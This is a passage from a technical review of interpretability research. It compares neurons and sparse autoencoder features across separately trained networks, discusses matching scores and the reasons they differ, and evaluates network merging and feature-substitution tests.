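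Two later papers give more detailed support. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, though some were mixed. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised sub-networks raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that this figure comes from one model. With the same limit on loss, the share of neurons that a model had to keep ranged from 21.5% to 37.9% across the Gemma 3 family and was smallest in the largest models.

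Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by both what activates them and what they add to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It adds the word "John" in both cases, though it looks mixed when judged only by its inputs.

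A neuron that detects one clear category can still lack a close counterpart in another network, because the two networks may divide a subject into different categories. Cammarata found that small versions of an image classifier had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. Suppose one network has a general car neuron and another has three specific ones, for kinds of car that are equally rare and never appear together. The general neuron's correlation with each specific one is about 1/√3, or 0.58, the same as if it mixed three unrelated features. Dravid and colleagues' theory does not include this difference in categories, which might also contribute to the falling share of matched neurons in larger models. Counting the three specific neurons as copies would be wrong, since each detects something the others do not.

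Another network might have one neuron that adds "John" for the software and a second that adds it for the Gospel. If the two uses are equally frequent and strong, each neuron would have a correlation of about 0.71 with a single neuron that handles both, and one-to-one matching would leave one of the two without a proper partner. Comparing outputs would show that all three neurons add "John". For models with the same vocabulary, a researcher could compare how strongly each neuron promotes each word. Dravid and colleagues calculate these strengths, but they use them to measure selectivity, not to match neurons.

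A simpler change to the scores is to split every neuron into its two poles, the positive and negative parts of its activation, before matching. In the earlier superposition example, neurons such as x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₂ limited the one-to-one score to about 0.5. Only one feature is active at a time in that example, so the positive part of x₁ − x₂ is exactly x₁ and the negative part is x₂. Matching the poles therefore gives six perfect pairs. Splitting should help only with neurons that have strong activations of both signs, like those in the Qwen models. The activation function in GPT-2 never goes below about −0.17, so splitting its neurons would change little.

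### What a low score leaves open

Without an answer key, a low one-to-one score may mean that two networks have unequal numbers of copies, that they mix or divide features differently, or that one of them lacks a feature. Other measurements of the same networks can narrow this down:

| Cause of the poor match | Best counterpart in semi-matching | Prediction from several units |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal numbers of copies | Close | Good |
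| Different mixtures or categories | Weak | Good |
| Missing feature | Weak | Poor |

Semi-matching identifies surplus copies fairly well, but separating mixtures from missing features is harder. A prediction can fail because of poor fitting, as probably happened in the deeper layers of the 2015 networks. It can also succeed when the feature is missing, because a sum of many units may reproduce a feature that the network never uses. In the fourth layer of those networks, 92% of units had no match above 0.5. The data rule out surplus copies as the main cause, but mixtures and missing features both remain possible explanations.

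Dravid and colleagues' correlations could also provide almost no evidence about whether two models share a very rare feature, because a feature that appears once in ten million tokens would appear about once in the text they used.

Researchers do know which neurons correspond when one model is a modified version of another. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to find the neurons responsible for a newly trained behaviour. Researchers could test a matching method on such pairs, but the test would be easy because the fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights.

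## Sparse autoencoder features compared across training runs

When two separately trained networks match poorly, they may have different features or may mix the same features differently. Training two SAEs on one network removes this ambiguity. Both SAEs receive the same activations, so any difference between their features must come from the SAEs. Their decoders share the same activation space, so their directions can be compared directly using cosine similarity.

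Researchers usually feed the activations to both SAEs in the same order, so only the random starting weights differ. Lim, Dasari and colleagues point out that a shared order probably makes features easier to match, but did not test whether features would recur if the order changed.

Agreement between runs is necessary, but not sufficient, to show that an SAE has found the features a network really uses. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that an SAE that cannot reproduce its own features from run to run cannot be reliably finding the true ones.

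### Shared features and orphans

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on a feedforward layer of the language model Pythia-160M. They counted a feature as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. By this rule, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Most features had either a close counterpart or nothing similar. Paulo and Belrose call the unmatched ones orphans. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE were still orphans in every comparison. Some orphans had a clear meaning, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

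The share of features that matched across training runs was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model than Pythia-160M. On Pythia-160M, the share fell as the dictionary grew and as more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. The Llama SAEs were also larger than the others, so the 30% figure could reflect the size of the model, the size of the dictionary, or both.

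Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, found a similar decline using one-to-one matching of decoder directions alone. Pairs of SAEs shared more than half of their features on GPT-2 and on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but only 22% at 3 billion parameters and 11% at 8 billion. These SAEs were trained on 100 to 150 million tokens, which may be too few for the larger models. The share also varied with the type of training text. On Pythia-2.8B, it was 29% for SAEs trained on text the model had generated and 13% for SAEs trained on a collection of instructions and answers.

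### Reappearance across 96 runs

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each individual feature comes back. They trained 96 SAEs, with 16,384 features each, on the activations of one GPT-2 layer. For every feature in one SAE, they calculated

reappearance rate = the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7.

Features reappeared across runs at an average rate of about 0.75. Many came back in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with relatively few in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Roughly half of the features were stable, and 8–10% were unstable. With more training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

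As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features were stable, so the agreement between SAEs on the trained model depends on what the model has learned. Automatically written explanations could not be used to tell the two models apart, since many features of the random model also received high interpretability scores.

Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some stable and some unstable features to find out how much each kind matters. Unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers switched off four times as many of them. Switching off the unstable features still had much less effect, both on how well the SAE rebuilt the activations and on GPT-2's next-word predictions when it used the rebuilt activations. Unstable features often depended on spelling. The word "substring" appeared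 in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in only 4% of their explanations, compared with 32% for stable features.

These tests measure average effects, so they could miss instability in a feature that responds to a rare but important kind of input.

### Surplus copies explain very little

The reappearance rate uses semi-matching, so several features can share a counterpart. But Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same set of matched features with one-to-one matching (the overlap of 0.978 mentioned earlier).

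This is the most direct evidence on whether duplicates distort one-to-one scores for SAEs. If a feature's one-to-one partner passes the threshold, its closest counterpart must pass too. Switching to one-to-one matching can therefore only remove features from the matched set, and an overlap of 0.978 means it removed about 2.2% of them. With an average reappearance rate of 0.75, about 12,300 of the 16,384 features have a match in any given run and about 4,100 do not. One-to-one matching adds only about 270 to the unmatched features.

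Any surplus copies would be among those 270 features. If one run had three copies of a feature and another had one, semi-matching would pair all three copies, while one-to-one matching would pair only one. The other 4,100 features have no close counterpart even when semi-matching lets copies share one, so correcting for duplicates could not recover them. The check would miss copies that occur in equal numbers in both runs, but those don't lower a one-to-one score.

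Other results agree. Paulo and Belrose counted essentially the same fraction of features as shared when they used each feature's highest cosine similarity instead of the Hungarian algorithm. Lim, Dasari and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates within single SAEs. The design of SAEs probably discourages duplicates. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features for each input, so two copies of a feature that are active together take up two of the k places to represent what one could.

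Spare features can still lower the match between runs when an SAE has more features than its data. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained SAEs with 160 features on data generated from 80 known features. The SAEs recovered the known features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but the average between runs was only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that several learned features can be equally good versions of one true feature, so different runs learn different versions.

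The average for the comparison with the truth also covers only the best 80 features, while the average between runs covers all 160. If the 80 useful features matched across runs at 0.95, an average of 0.59 for the 80 spare ones would bring the overall average down to 0.77. Grouping might help in this case, but Song and colleagues expect real language data to contain far more features than an SAE has room for. When they trained 80-feature SAEs on data made from 800 features, both averages were low (0.75 and 0.60).

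The 0.7 threshold could hide other differences. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart and share only 49% of their squared length, so a feature could count as reproduced even if half of it had changed. Most matches seem to be better than that, since stable features and their counterparts were usually active on the same tokens. Lim, Dasari and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.87 even among the tenth of features with the fewest close neighbours. The threshold also hides differences among missing features, because a feature with a best cosine of 0.69 counts as missing just like one with a best cosine of 0.1.

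### Two sets of features for the same plane

If copies don't explain the unmatched features, different runs may be describing the same activations with different directions. Suppose that part of the activations varies in a plane. An SAE's feature strengths cannot be negative, so it needs directions on all sides to reach every point. SAE P uses north, east, south and west. SAE Q uses the same four directions turned by 45 degrees. Both can rebuild any point exactly with two active features. For example, the point three steps east and one step north is

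- in P: 3 × east + 1 × north
- in Q: 2.83 × north-east + 1.41 × south-east

The cosines between the two sets of features are:

| | North-east | South-east | South-west | North-west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| **East** | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| **South** | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| **West** | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The best one-to-one matching averages 0.71. No entry in the table is higher, so reordering Q's features can't improve the score, and semi-matching gives the same result. Grouping duplicates doesn't help either, because the features within each SAE are perpendicular or opposite to one another. Yet P and Q cover the same plane, so a score that compared the planes would be 1.

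The unrounded cosine is 0.707, so a threshold of 0.7 would count all four features as shared and a threshold of 0.71 would count none. Each direction in P is within 45 degrees of some direction in Q however Q is rotated, so all four features always pass at 0.7. The cosine can be lower if an SAE instead reaches every point of the plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, because a feature midway between two of them has a cosine of only 0.5 with each. In four dimensions, two SAEs with eight directions each can cover the same space with no cosine between their features above 0.5, and in sixteen dimensions the highest cosine can be as low as 0.25.

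Sparsity can favour one set of directions. If most activations lie along the four main compass points, P, whose features point in those directions, usually needs one active feature to represent an activation. Q, whose features point along the diagonals, needs two. Some SAEs are trained with an L1 penalty, which adds up the feature strengths. For an activation one step east, the penalty is 1 for P and about 1.41 for Q, so training favours P. A TopK SAE with k of at least 2 has no such penalty, and P and Q score equally well on its training objective.

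This may be why SAEs with an L1 penalty are more consistent. In the GPT-2 experiments, only 0.3% of their features were unstable, compared with 9.8% for TopK SAEs with about the same number of active features. However, the L1 SAEs accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs. Raising k from 32 to 80 in the TopK SAEs increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%.

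Under certain mathematical conditions, sparse data allow only one set of features. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes one based on the *spark* of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation can be written in two different ways with m or fewer active features. Song and colleagues adapt a related theorem about two dictionaries. If both reconstruct the data exactly with k active features, and different combinations of features never give the same result, the dictionaries are identical except for the order and scaling of their features.

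The compass example fails this condition because north plus south gives zero, the same as using no features. Real SAEs are also far from meeting the theorem's requirements, since they do not reconstruct activations exactly and the guarantee applies to a specially chosen set of k·C(n, k)² examples, where n is the number of features and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16,384 features and k = 64, that is more than 10^360 examples. Far fewer can be enough in practice. In a test with 16 features and k = 3, TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.97 from 50,000 examples, compared with the 940,800 given by the formula.

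Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to test the idea of a shared subspace. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Across runs, SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself still matched across runs much better than chance.

For the real GPT-2 SAEs, the researchers compared the main directions along which the unstable features vary. One run's directions described a second run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own directions did. The unstable features also spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable features.

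These results fit the shared-subspace explanation but are weaker evidence for it than the artificial test. A subspace of 450 dimensions is much larger than a plane. If two runs drew their unstable features at random from the same elongated cloud of directions, the two sets would also have similar main directions, even if no feature in one run were a simple mixture of a few features in the other. A more direct test would check whether each unstable feature can be rebuilt from a few features in another SAE. The number must be small because a full dictionary of 16,384 features can normally be combined to produce any vector in 768 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown every unstable feature arises this way.

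Lim, Dasari and colleagues found that in SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a randomly chosen stable feature had closer neighbours than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. They had expected features with many close neighbours to be less stable, because a crowded region would leave more freedom to choose different directions. The result means that crowding by itself is not a sign that features are interchangeable, but it doesn't rule out the shared-subspace explanation, which concerns the features that fail to reappear.

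### Feature splitting and dictionaries of unequal size

SAEs can also divide the same subject more or less finely. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one general feature with several specific ones. For example, a feature for base64-encoded text split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features. Because a one-to-one matching between SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features must leave half of the larger one unmatched, they let groups of features of any size correspond. They first set aside the larger SAE's novel features, those whose cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. They then linked all pairs at or above this threshold and treated each connected set of features as one group.

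They found that features merge as well as split. They illustrate this with an SAE that has six features, for three colours and three shapes, and a larger one that has nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. Each of the nine merges a colour with a shape, so they are not simply a more detailed version of the six. Training for sparsity favours the merged features because the larger SAE can represent a blue square with one active feature instead of two.

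Suppose the six simple features are perpendicular and each combination mixes its colour and shape equally. "Blue square" has a cosine of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square". At a threshold of 0.7, all 15 features form a single connected group, which includes pairs with nothing in common, such as "blue square" and "red circle". Raising the threshold to 0.71 removes every link. This is an extreme case of near-equivalence not being transitive.

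Two SAEs of the same size could also split a subject differently, like the image classifiers with general and specific car neurons. If a general feature in one SAE is an equal mix of perpendicular specific features in the other, its cosine with each is 0.707 when there are two and 0.577 when there are three. The two-way split would count as a match under the usual threshold, and the three-way split would count as a missing feature. Removing duplicates wouldn't change either result.

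### What more training data can achieve

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when an SAE trained on a fraction of the data would have the same features as one trained on all of it. They proved that the two sets of features become identical, apart from their order, as the amount of data grows, if four conditions hold:

1. Both SAEs have the same design and training objective, and their data come from the same distribution.
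2. With enough data, the average loss on each sample approaches the true average for every setting of the weights.
3. Training gets ever closer to the lowest possible loss.
4. All the settings with the lowest loss have the same features, up to a permutation. This is the identifiability condition.

The theorem measures the distance between decoders as

min over P of ‖D − D′P‖,

where D and D′ hold the decoder directions, scaled to length one, and P reorders the columns of D′. It uses the same measure for encoders. As in a one-to-one score, searching over all orders removes any effect of relabelling. The compass example breaks the fourth condition if P and Q have equal losses. The third condition is also doubtful in practice, as Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local optima in SAE training.

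Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. These are the results for the language model Gemma-2-2B and two SAE designs. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies the limit across a batch of inputs.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same counterpart | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: same counterpart | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
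| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

"Same counterpart" means that matching by encoder and matching by decoder pick the same reference feature. A strict match also requires both cosines to be above 0.7. With 5 million tokens, most BatchTopK features already had an identifiable counterpart, but hardly any were close to it. By 25 to 50 million tokens, the SAEs often reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not guarantee the same features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a more extreme case, in which reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity between decoders was within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries.

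The SAEs in the table probably started from the same random weights as the reference. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in both SAEs. For example, feature 2782 in one matches feature 2782 in the other. With at least 16,384 features, this would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. The figures therefore show how the amount of data affects agreement, and SAEs with different seeds might agree less.

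### Why published figures differ so much

The lowest figures come from *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), which examines how SAE features change when pruning sets some of a language model's weights to zero. The paper defines three match rates using decoder cosines and a threshold: a one-way rate based on semi-matching, a greedy one-to-one rate, and a mutual rate based on mutual nearest neighbours.

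For any two SAEs, the one-way rate is at least as high as the greedy rate, which is at least as high as the mutual rate. In the three-unit table in the first section, the one-way rate at a threshold of 0.7 is 3/3. The greedy rate is 2/3, because greedy matching pairs a1 with b1 and a3 with b2, which leaves a2 with b3, a pair below the threshold. The mutual rate is 1/3, because b2 is closer to a1 than to a3.

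Borobia and colleagues reported the mutual rate because it is the strictest. It was only 1.1–3.9% between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. Limited training data is more likely to be the main reason for the low rate than the choice of rule. These SAEs were trained on activations from just 1.5 million tokens, reused many times, and one-to-one matching made little difference to the results for GPT-2.

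The same study found much higher rates between SAEs trained on the original model and SAEs trained on its pruned versions. For Gemma 3 with 30% of its weights removed, the rate was 52% or 67%, depending on the pruning method. Removing 30% of a model's weights is unlikely to change its features far less than changing an SAE's random seed does. The rates are probably higher because the SAEs in these comparisons all used seed 0, and so began with the same weights and stayed close to them.

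This could also explain the study's most surprising result, that rarely active features survived pruning best. Under the gentler method, 85% of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 35% of the most active fifth. Rarely active features receive few updates and would stay near their shared starting directions. When Song and colleagues compared runs with different seeds, they found the opposite pattern, with average cosines rising from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. Shared starting weights may have misled other researchers too. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, and they suspect that earlier success in matching its features across layers depended on that shared seed.

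Requiring the encoders to agree can make a larger difference than the matching rule. For SAEs trained on handwritten digits, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports a one-way rate of 48% but a strict rate of 1.7% when both encoder and decoder had to match. The strict rule adds both one-to-one matching and the encoder test, so the gap between the two rates does not measure duplicates. On Pythia-70M, a penalty on large weights raised the strict rate from under 2% to about 35% of the active features. In one setting, however, the penalty also cut the number of active features from 16,384 to 1,699, and smaller dictionaries tend to agree more.

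Whether features are matched by decoder direction or by activity seems to matter less. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared several methods on the vision model CLIP, and their ranking was the same either way. For ReLU SAEs, the average decoder cosine was 0.525 when features were matched by decoder direction and 0.496 when they were matched by how strongly they responded to 50,000 images.

Some studies of SAEs with an L1 penalty report very high shares of stable features. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that up to 81% of such an SAE's features were stable, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which more than 90% were shared between seeds, though in smaller SAEs. Other high scores are average cosines rather than shares of features. Song and colleagues report an average of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, after choosing the training settings that gave the most consistent features.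 Many features can lack a match even when the average is this high. For example, if 70% of features had a cosine of 0.97 with their counterparts and 30% had a cosine of 0.40, the average would be about 0.80. In the Pythia-70M SAEs of Lim, Dasari and colleagues, the average best cosine was 0.79, but only 64% of features had a match above the threshold in both of the other runs.

| Study | Model | Training tokens | What it counts | Result |
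|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 500 million | Average cosine, one-to-one | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 1 billion | Decoder match in another run, on average | 75% |
| Lim, Dasari and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 1 billion | Decoder match in both other runs | 64% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 8 billion | Encoder and decoder match, one-to-one | 42% |
| Cho and colleagues | Llama 8B | 150 million | Decoder match, one-to-one | 9–11% |
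| Borobia and colleagues | Three models of 1–2 billion parameters | 1.5 million, reused | Mutual decoder match | 1–4% |

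## Merging networks and substituting features

Interventions test more directly than cosine similarity whether the difference between two features matters to the network. A cosine of 0.7, for example, does not show this. If two units are equivalent, replacing one with the other or averaging the two should leave the network's behavior almost unchanged.

Averaging weights can fail even when the units are equivalent. Suppose network A computes 2 relu(x) with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1, and network B computes the same function with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2. The two units correlate perfectly, and either could replace the other after rescaling. But averaging makes both weights 1.5, so the merged network computes 2.25 relu(x).

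### Aligning and averaging two networks

To merge two networks by permutation, one matches their units, reorders network B to fit network A, and averages the weights. For layer i,

W_i = ½(W_i^A + P_i W_i^B P_{i−1}ᵀ).

P_i reorders B's units to match the order of their partners in A, and P_{i−1}ᵀ reorders their incoming weights to match the new order of the previous layer.

The average is the midpoint of a straight line between the two sets of weights. Researchers often measure the loss at other points on the line, and call two networks linearly connected if the loss stays about as low as at the ends. A rise in the loss can also mean that the search missed the right permutation.

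*ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training* (Stoica, Bolya and colleagues, 2023) traces this work to a 2021 conjecture by Rahim Entezari and colleagues that large enough networks trained on the same task are usually linearly connected after a suitable permutation of their units. Entezari's group proved a version for networks with random weights, d inputs and one hidden layer of h units. Their bound on the gap between the merged network's output and the average of the two original outputs shrinks roughly as h^(−1/(2d+4)). With ten inputs, halving this bound requires a hidden layer about 17 million times as wide, so the support for the conjecture comes mainly from experiments.

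In those experiments, merging matched networks loses much less accuracy when the networks are wider. *Harmony in Diversity* (Horoi, Orozco Camacho and colleagues, 2024) merged pairs of ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. At eight times the standard width, the original networks averaged 78.8% accuracy, and the merged networks reached 14.0% without alignment, 72.9% after matching by responses and 74.3% after matching by weights. At the standard width, matching by responses gave only 28.8%, compared with 69.2% for the originals.

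Low accuracy after merging does not necessarily mean that the matches were bad. If two units each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r, their average has a standard deviation of √((1 + r)/2), which is 0.87 for r = 0.5. Ten layers that each shrank the signal by this factor would leave less than a quarter of it. A 2022 method called REPAIR corrects for this by restoring each merged unit's mean and standard deviation. Horoi and colleagues tested it on wide VGG networks, an older type of image classifier, with an original accuracy of 88.2% on CIFAR-10:

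| Alignment before averaging | Without REPAIR | With REPAIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 73.8% |
| Permutation, matched by responses | 62.6% | 88.4% |
| Permutation, matched by weights | 73.7% | 88.9% |
| Linear combinations of units (CCA Merge) | 84.4% | 88.2% |

The last method, from Horoi and colleagues, replaces the permutation with a more flexible transformation. Its large advantage disappears once REPAIR restores the scale, so the advantage is poor evidence that linear combinations give better counterparts.

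The top row is a bigger problem for using merging as a test of matching. Networks merged without alignment reached 73.8% accuracy, when guessing would give 10%. At the standard width, the same treatment gave 29.9% without alignment and 84.6% with a permutation, so alignment does help there. A merged network can work well even when its averaged units had different features, as with the very wide networks of Ito and colleagues.

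Merging separately trained transformers is harder because permutations cover only part of their symmetry. Bürgin and colleagues averaged vision transformers in 2026, and the merged models performed well below the originals even with fixed weights. Horoi and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers in language processing typically merge models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. Such models need no alignment, so merging them is a weak test of how well a matching method works.

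### Merging units within a network

The ZipIt! method of Stoica and colleagues also lets two units of the same network merge. For each layer of n units, it works as follows:

1. Put the n units of A and the n units of B in one list, and compute the correlation between every two of the 2n units.
2. Pair the two most correlated units, wherever they come from, and remove them from the list. Repeat until there are n pairs.
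3. Average each pair to make one unit of the merged layer.
4. Adjust the next layer so that it uses each merged unit wherever it used either of the originals.

If the method allows only pairs across networks, it reduces to merging by permutation.

In the earlier example, network A has units f, f, f and g, and network B has units f, g, g and g. A permutation can make only two good pairs and has to average f with g in the other two. ZipIt! can use all four copies of each feature across the two networks, so it makes two perfect pairs of f and two of g, which preserves both features.

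Pairing still fails for A and C, where A has f, f, f and g, and C has f, f, f and h. Once the copies of f are paired, only g and h are left, and the method averages them although they are unrelated. An optional version lets merged units merge again, so it can reduce the six copies of f to two and keep g and h separate.

Stoica and colleagues also prove a bound for networks with redundant units. If at least a share Γ of the units in each network is redundant, the bound on the loss from merging falls from roughly h^(−1/(2d+4)) to

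(h / (1 − 2Γ))^(−1/(2d+4)) for Γ below 0.5, and to 0 otherwise.

For ten inputs and Γ = 0.25, this lowers the bound by only about 3%. At Γ = 0.5 the bound drops to zero, whether or not the networks share features. The proof counts units as redundant if they are in zero groups, which have no effect on the output. If half of each network is redundant, the merged network has room for the useful half of both.

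For example, let A compute 4 relu(x₁) and B compute 4 relu(x₂), each with one spare unit whose outgoing weight is 0. The spare units' incoming weights don't affect the outputs, so we can set A's spare unit to relu(x₂) and B's to relu(x₁). The averaged network then computes 2 relu(x₁) + 2 relu(x₂), which is exactly the average of the two outputs, even though A and B had no useful feature in common.

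The theorem also assumes that the weights are random draws from a continuous distribution. Such a network has almost no chance of containing two identical units or an outgoing weight of exactly zero, so Γ would be 0 and the bound would be no better than the old one. The argument explains how redundancy could help, but it doesn't show that it helps in trained networks.

### Gains from redundancy and from different tasks

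In their main experiments, Stoica and colleagues merged networks trained on different classes. One network learned five of the CIFAR-10 classes and the other learned the remaining five. Merging by permutation gave 58.4% accuracy on all ten classes, and ZipIt! gave 79.1%. Running both networks and combining their outputs gave 87.4%.

Leaving the last seven of 20 layers unmerged raised the accuracy of ZipIt! to 83.8%. This version keeps two separate sets of later layers and needs about a third more computation, so the extra gain says nothing about matching. The comparison between fully merged networks is the relevant one, and it depends on both the classes and the network:

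| Networks and training data | Permutation | ZipIt! |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNets, same CIFAR-100 images | 72.9% | 72.5% |
| Wide ResNets, CIFAR-100 split 80/20 and 20/80 by class | 62.1% | 61.4% |
| Wide ResNets, different halves of the CIFAR-100 classes | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| ResNet-50, different sets of 200 ImageNet classes | 8.6% | 8.6% |

The first three rows come from Horoi and colleagues and the last from Stoica and colleagues. ZipIt! helped only when the networks had learned entirely different classes. In that case, many units have no counterpart in the other network, and a permutation has to average them with unrelated units. ZipIt! can instead merge similar units within each network to make room for features that only one network has.

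This also requires spare units. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Stoica and colleagues, ZipIt! did no better than permutation below four times the standard width. In wider networks, it worked best when at least 80% of the merges could be within a network. On ImageNet, allowing such merges made no difference, and Stoica and colleagues infer that those networks had little redundancy. The type of training may also have contributed, since the ImageNet networks were trained on ordinary class labels, while the CIFAR networks were trained to produce a shared numerical description of each class name. When they used ordinary labels on CIFAR-100, all the methods did much worse.

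The result for networks trained on the same images matters most for one-to-one scores. If these networks often had different numbers of copies of the same features, ZipIt! should have beaten permutation, as it does for A and B. Instead, it did slightly worse at all four widths tested. ZipIt! chooses its pairs greedily, while the permutation method finds the pairing with the best total. But an exact search is unlikely to improve ZipIt! much, since on the CIFAR-10 task it raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.6%. The networks might still contain copies in equal numbers, which a permutation can match without loss.

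Stoica and colleagues also tried clustering the units with k-means and averaging each cluster. Accuracy fell to 29.1%, below the 43.0% from averaging without alignment. Clustering evidently merged units that needed to stay separate, and any score that groups units by similarity could have the same problem.

### Matching through a third network

A matching method that finds real counterparts should produce consistent matches across three networks. If unit c of network C matches unit a of network A, and a matches unit b of network B, then matching C directly with B should also pair c with b.

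Horoi and colleagues tested this on six wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. On average, between 50% and 80% of the neurons had a different match when matched through a third network than when matched directly. This may explain why merging many networks by permutation works badly. When the number of merged ResNets rose from two to 20, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points with permutation merging and by less than 4 points with CCA Merge.

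Ties between equivalent units could produce such a result without any real error. Suppose all three networks contain the same groups of interchangeable units, and matching always pairs units from the right groups but does so at random within each group. The two routes would then agree on an average of one unit per group, just as the number of orbits limits index accuracy. Disagreement of 50% to 80% would require groups to average two to five units.

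A unit would have a correlation of 1 with an exact copy in another network. Horoi and colleagues found that even the highest correlations in the layers they examined were well below 1, so exact copies cannot be the explanation. But each unit's five highest correlations were all fairly high, so noisy copies remain possible.

Unreliable matches could explain the disagreement equally well. In the same type of network, the permutation failed to pair 25% to 50% of neurons with their most correlated counterpart. Suppose these are the unreliable matches, that matches are independent, and that the two routes agree only when all three matches involved are reliable. The routes would then agree for 0.75³ to 0.5³ of neurons and disagree for 58% to 88%, which is about the range that Horoi and colleagues observed. This calculation is rough, since a second-best partner can be a good match.

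To separate the explanations, one could take every neuron c whose two routes disagree and compare its direct partner b with its indirect partner b′, using new inputs:

| Correlation of c with b and with b′ | Correlation between b and b′ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High with both | High | b and b′ are near-copies |
| Moderate with both | Low | B divides c's feature between b and b′ |
| High with b, low with b′ | Low | The route through A went wrong, perhaps because A lacks the feature |
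| Low with both | Low | c has no good counterpart in B |

The correlation between b and b′ is essential. If c is an equal mixture of two unrelated units, it has a correlation of 0.71 with each, so the two tie perfectly even though they are not interchangeable. In the first case, one could also swap b and b′ before merging and check that accuracy stays the same.

Some partners may change only because the similarities come from a limited sample of inputs. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) prove that if sampling changes every measured distance by at most ε, a unit in a semi-matching keeps its true nearest counterpart whenever the second nearest is more than 2ε farther away. Matches with smaller gaps are uncertain and could be reported separately.

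Horoi and colleagues found that the direct and indirect transformations were closer for CCA Merge than for permutations, measured by the size of the difference between the two matrices. However, a permutation consists of zeros and ones, so matching a unit to a different partner always counts as a large difference, even if the two partners are near-copies of each other. The difference would be smaller for a method that spreads its weight over several units.

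### Replacing one SAE feature with another

A substitution test replaces an SAE feature's term in the rebuilt activation with the matched feature's term, then measures how much worse the language model predicts the next token.

Passing a cosine threshold of 0.7 does not make a feature a good substitute. If both directions have length one and the same strength z, the swap changes the rebuilt activation by z√(2 − 2c), where c is their cosine. For c = 0.7 this is 0.77z, compared with z for deleting the feature altogether. At c = 0.5, substitution changes the activation as much as deletion does. A useful score would therefore compare the two interventions:

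(loss after deletion − loss after substitution) / (loss after deletion − original loss).

It is 1 if the substitute works as well as the original and 0 if it is no better than nothing.

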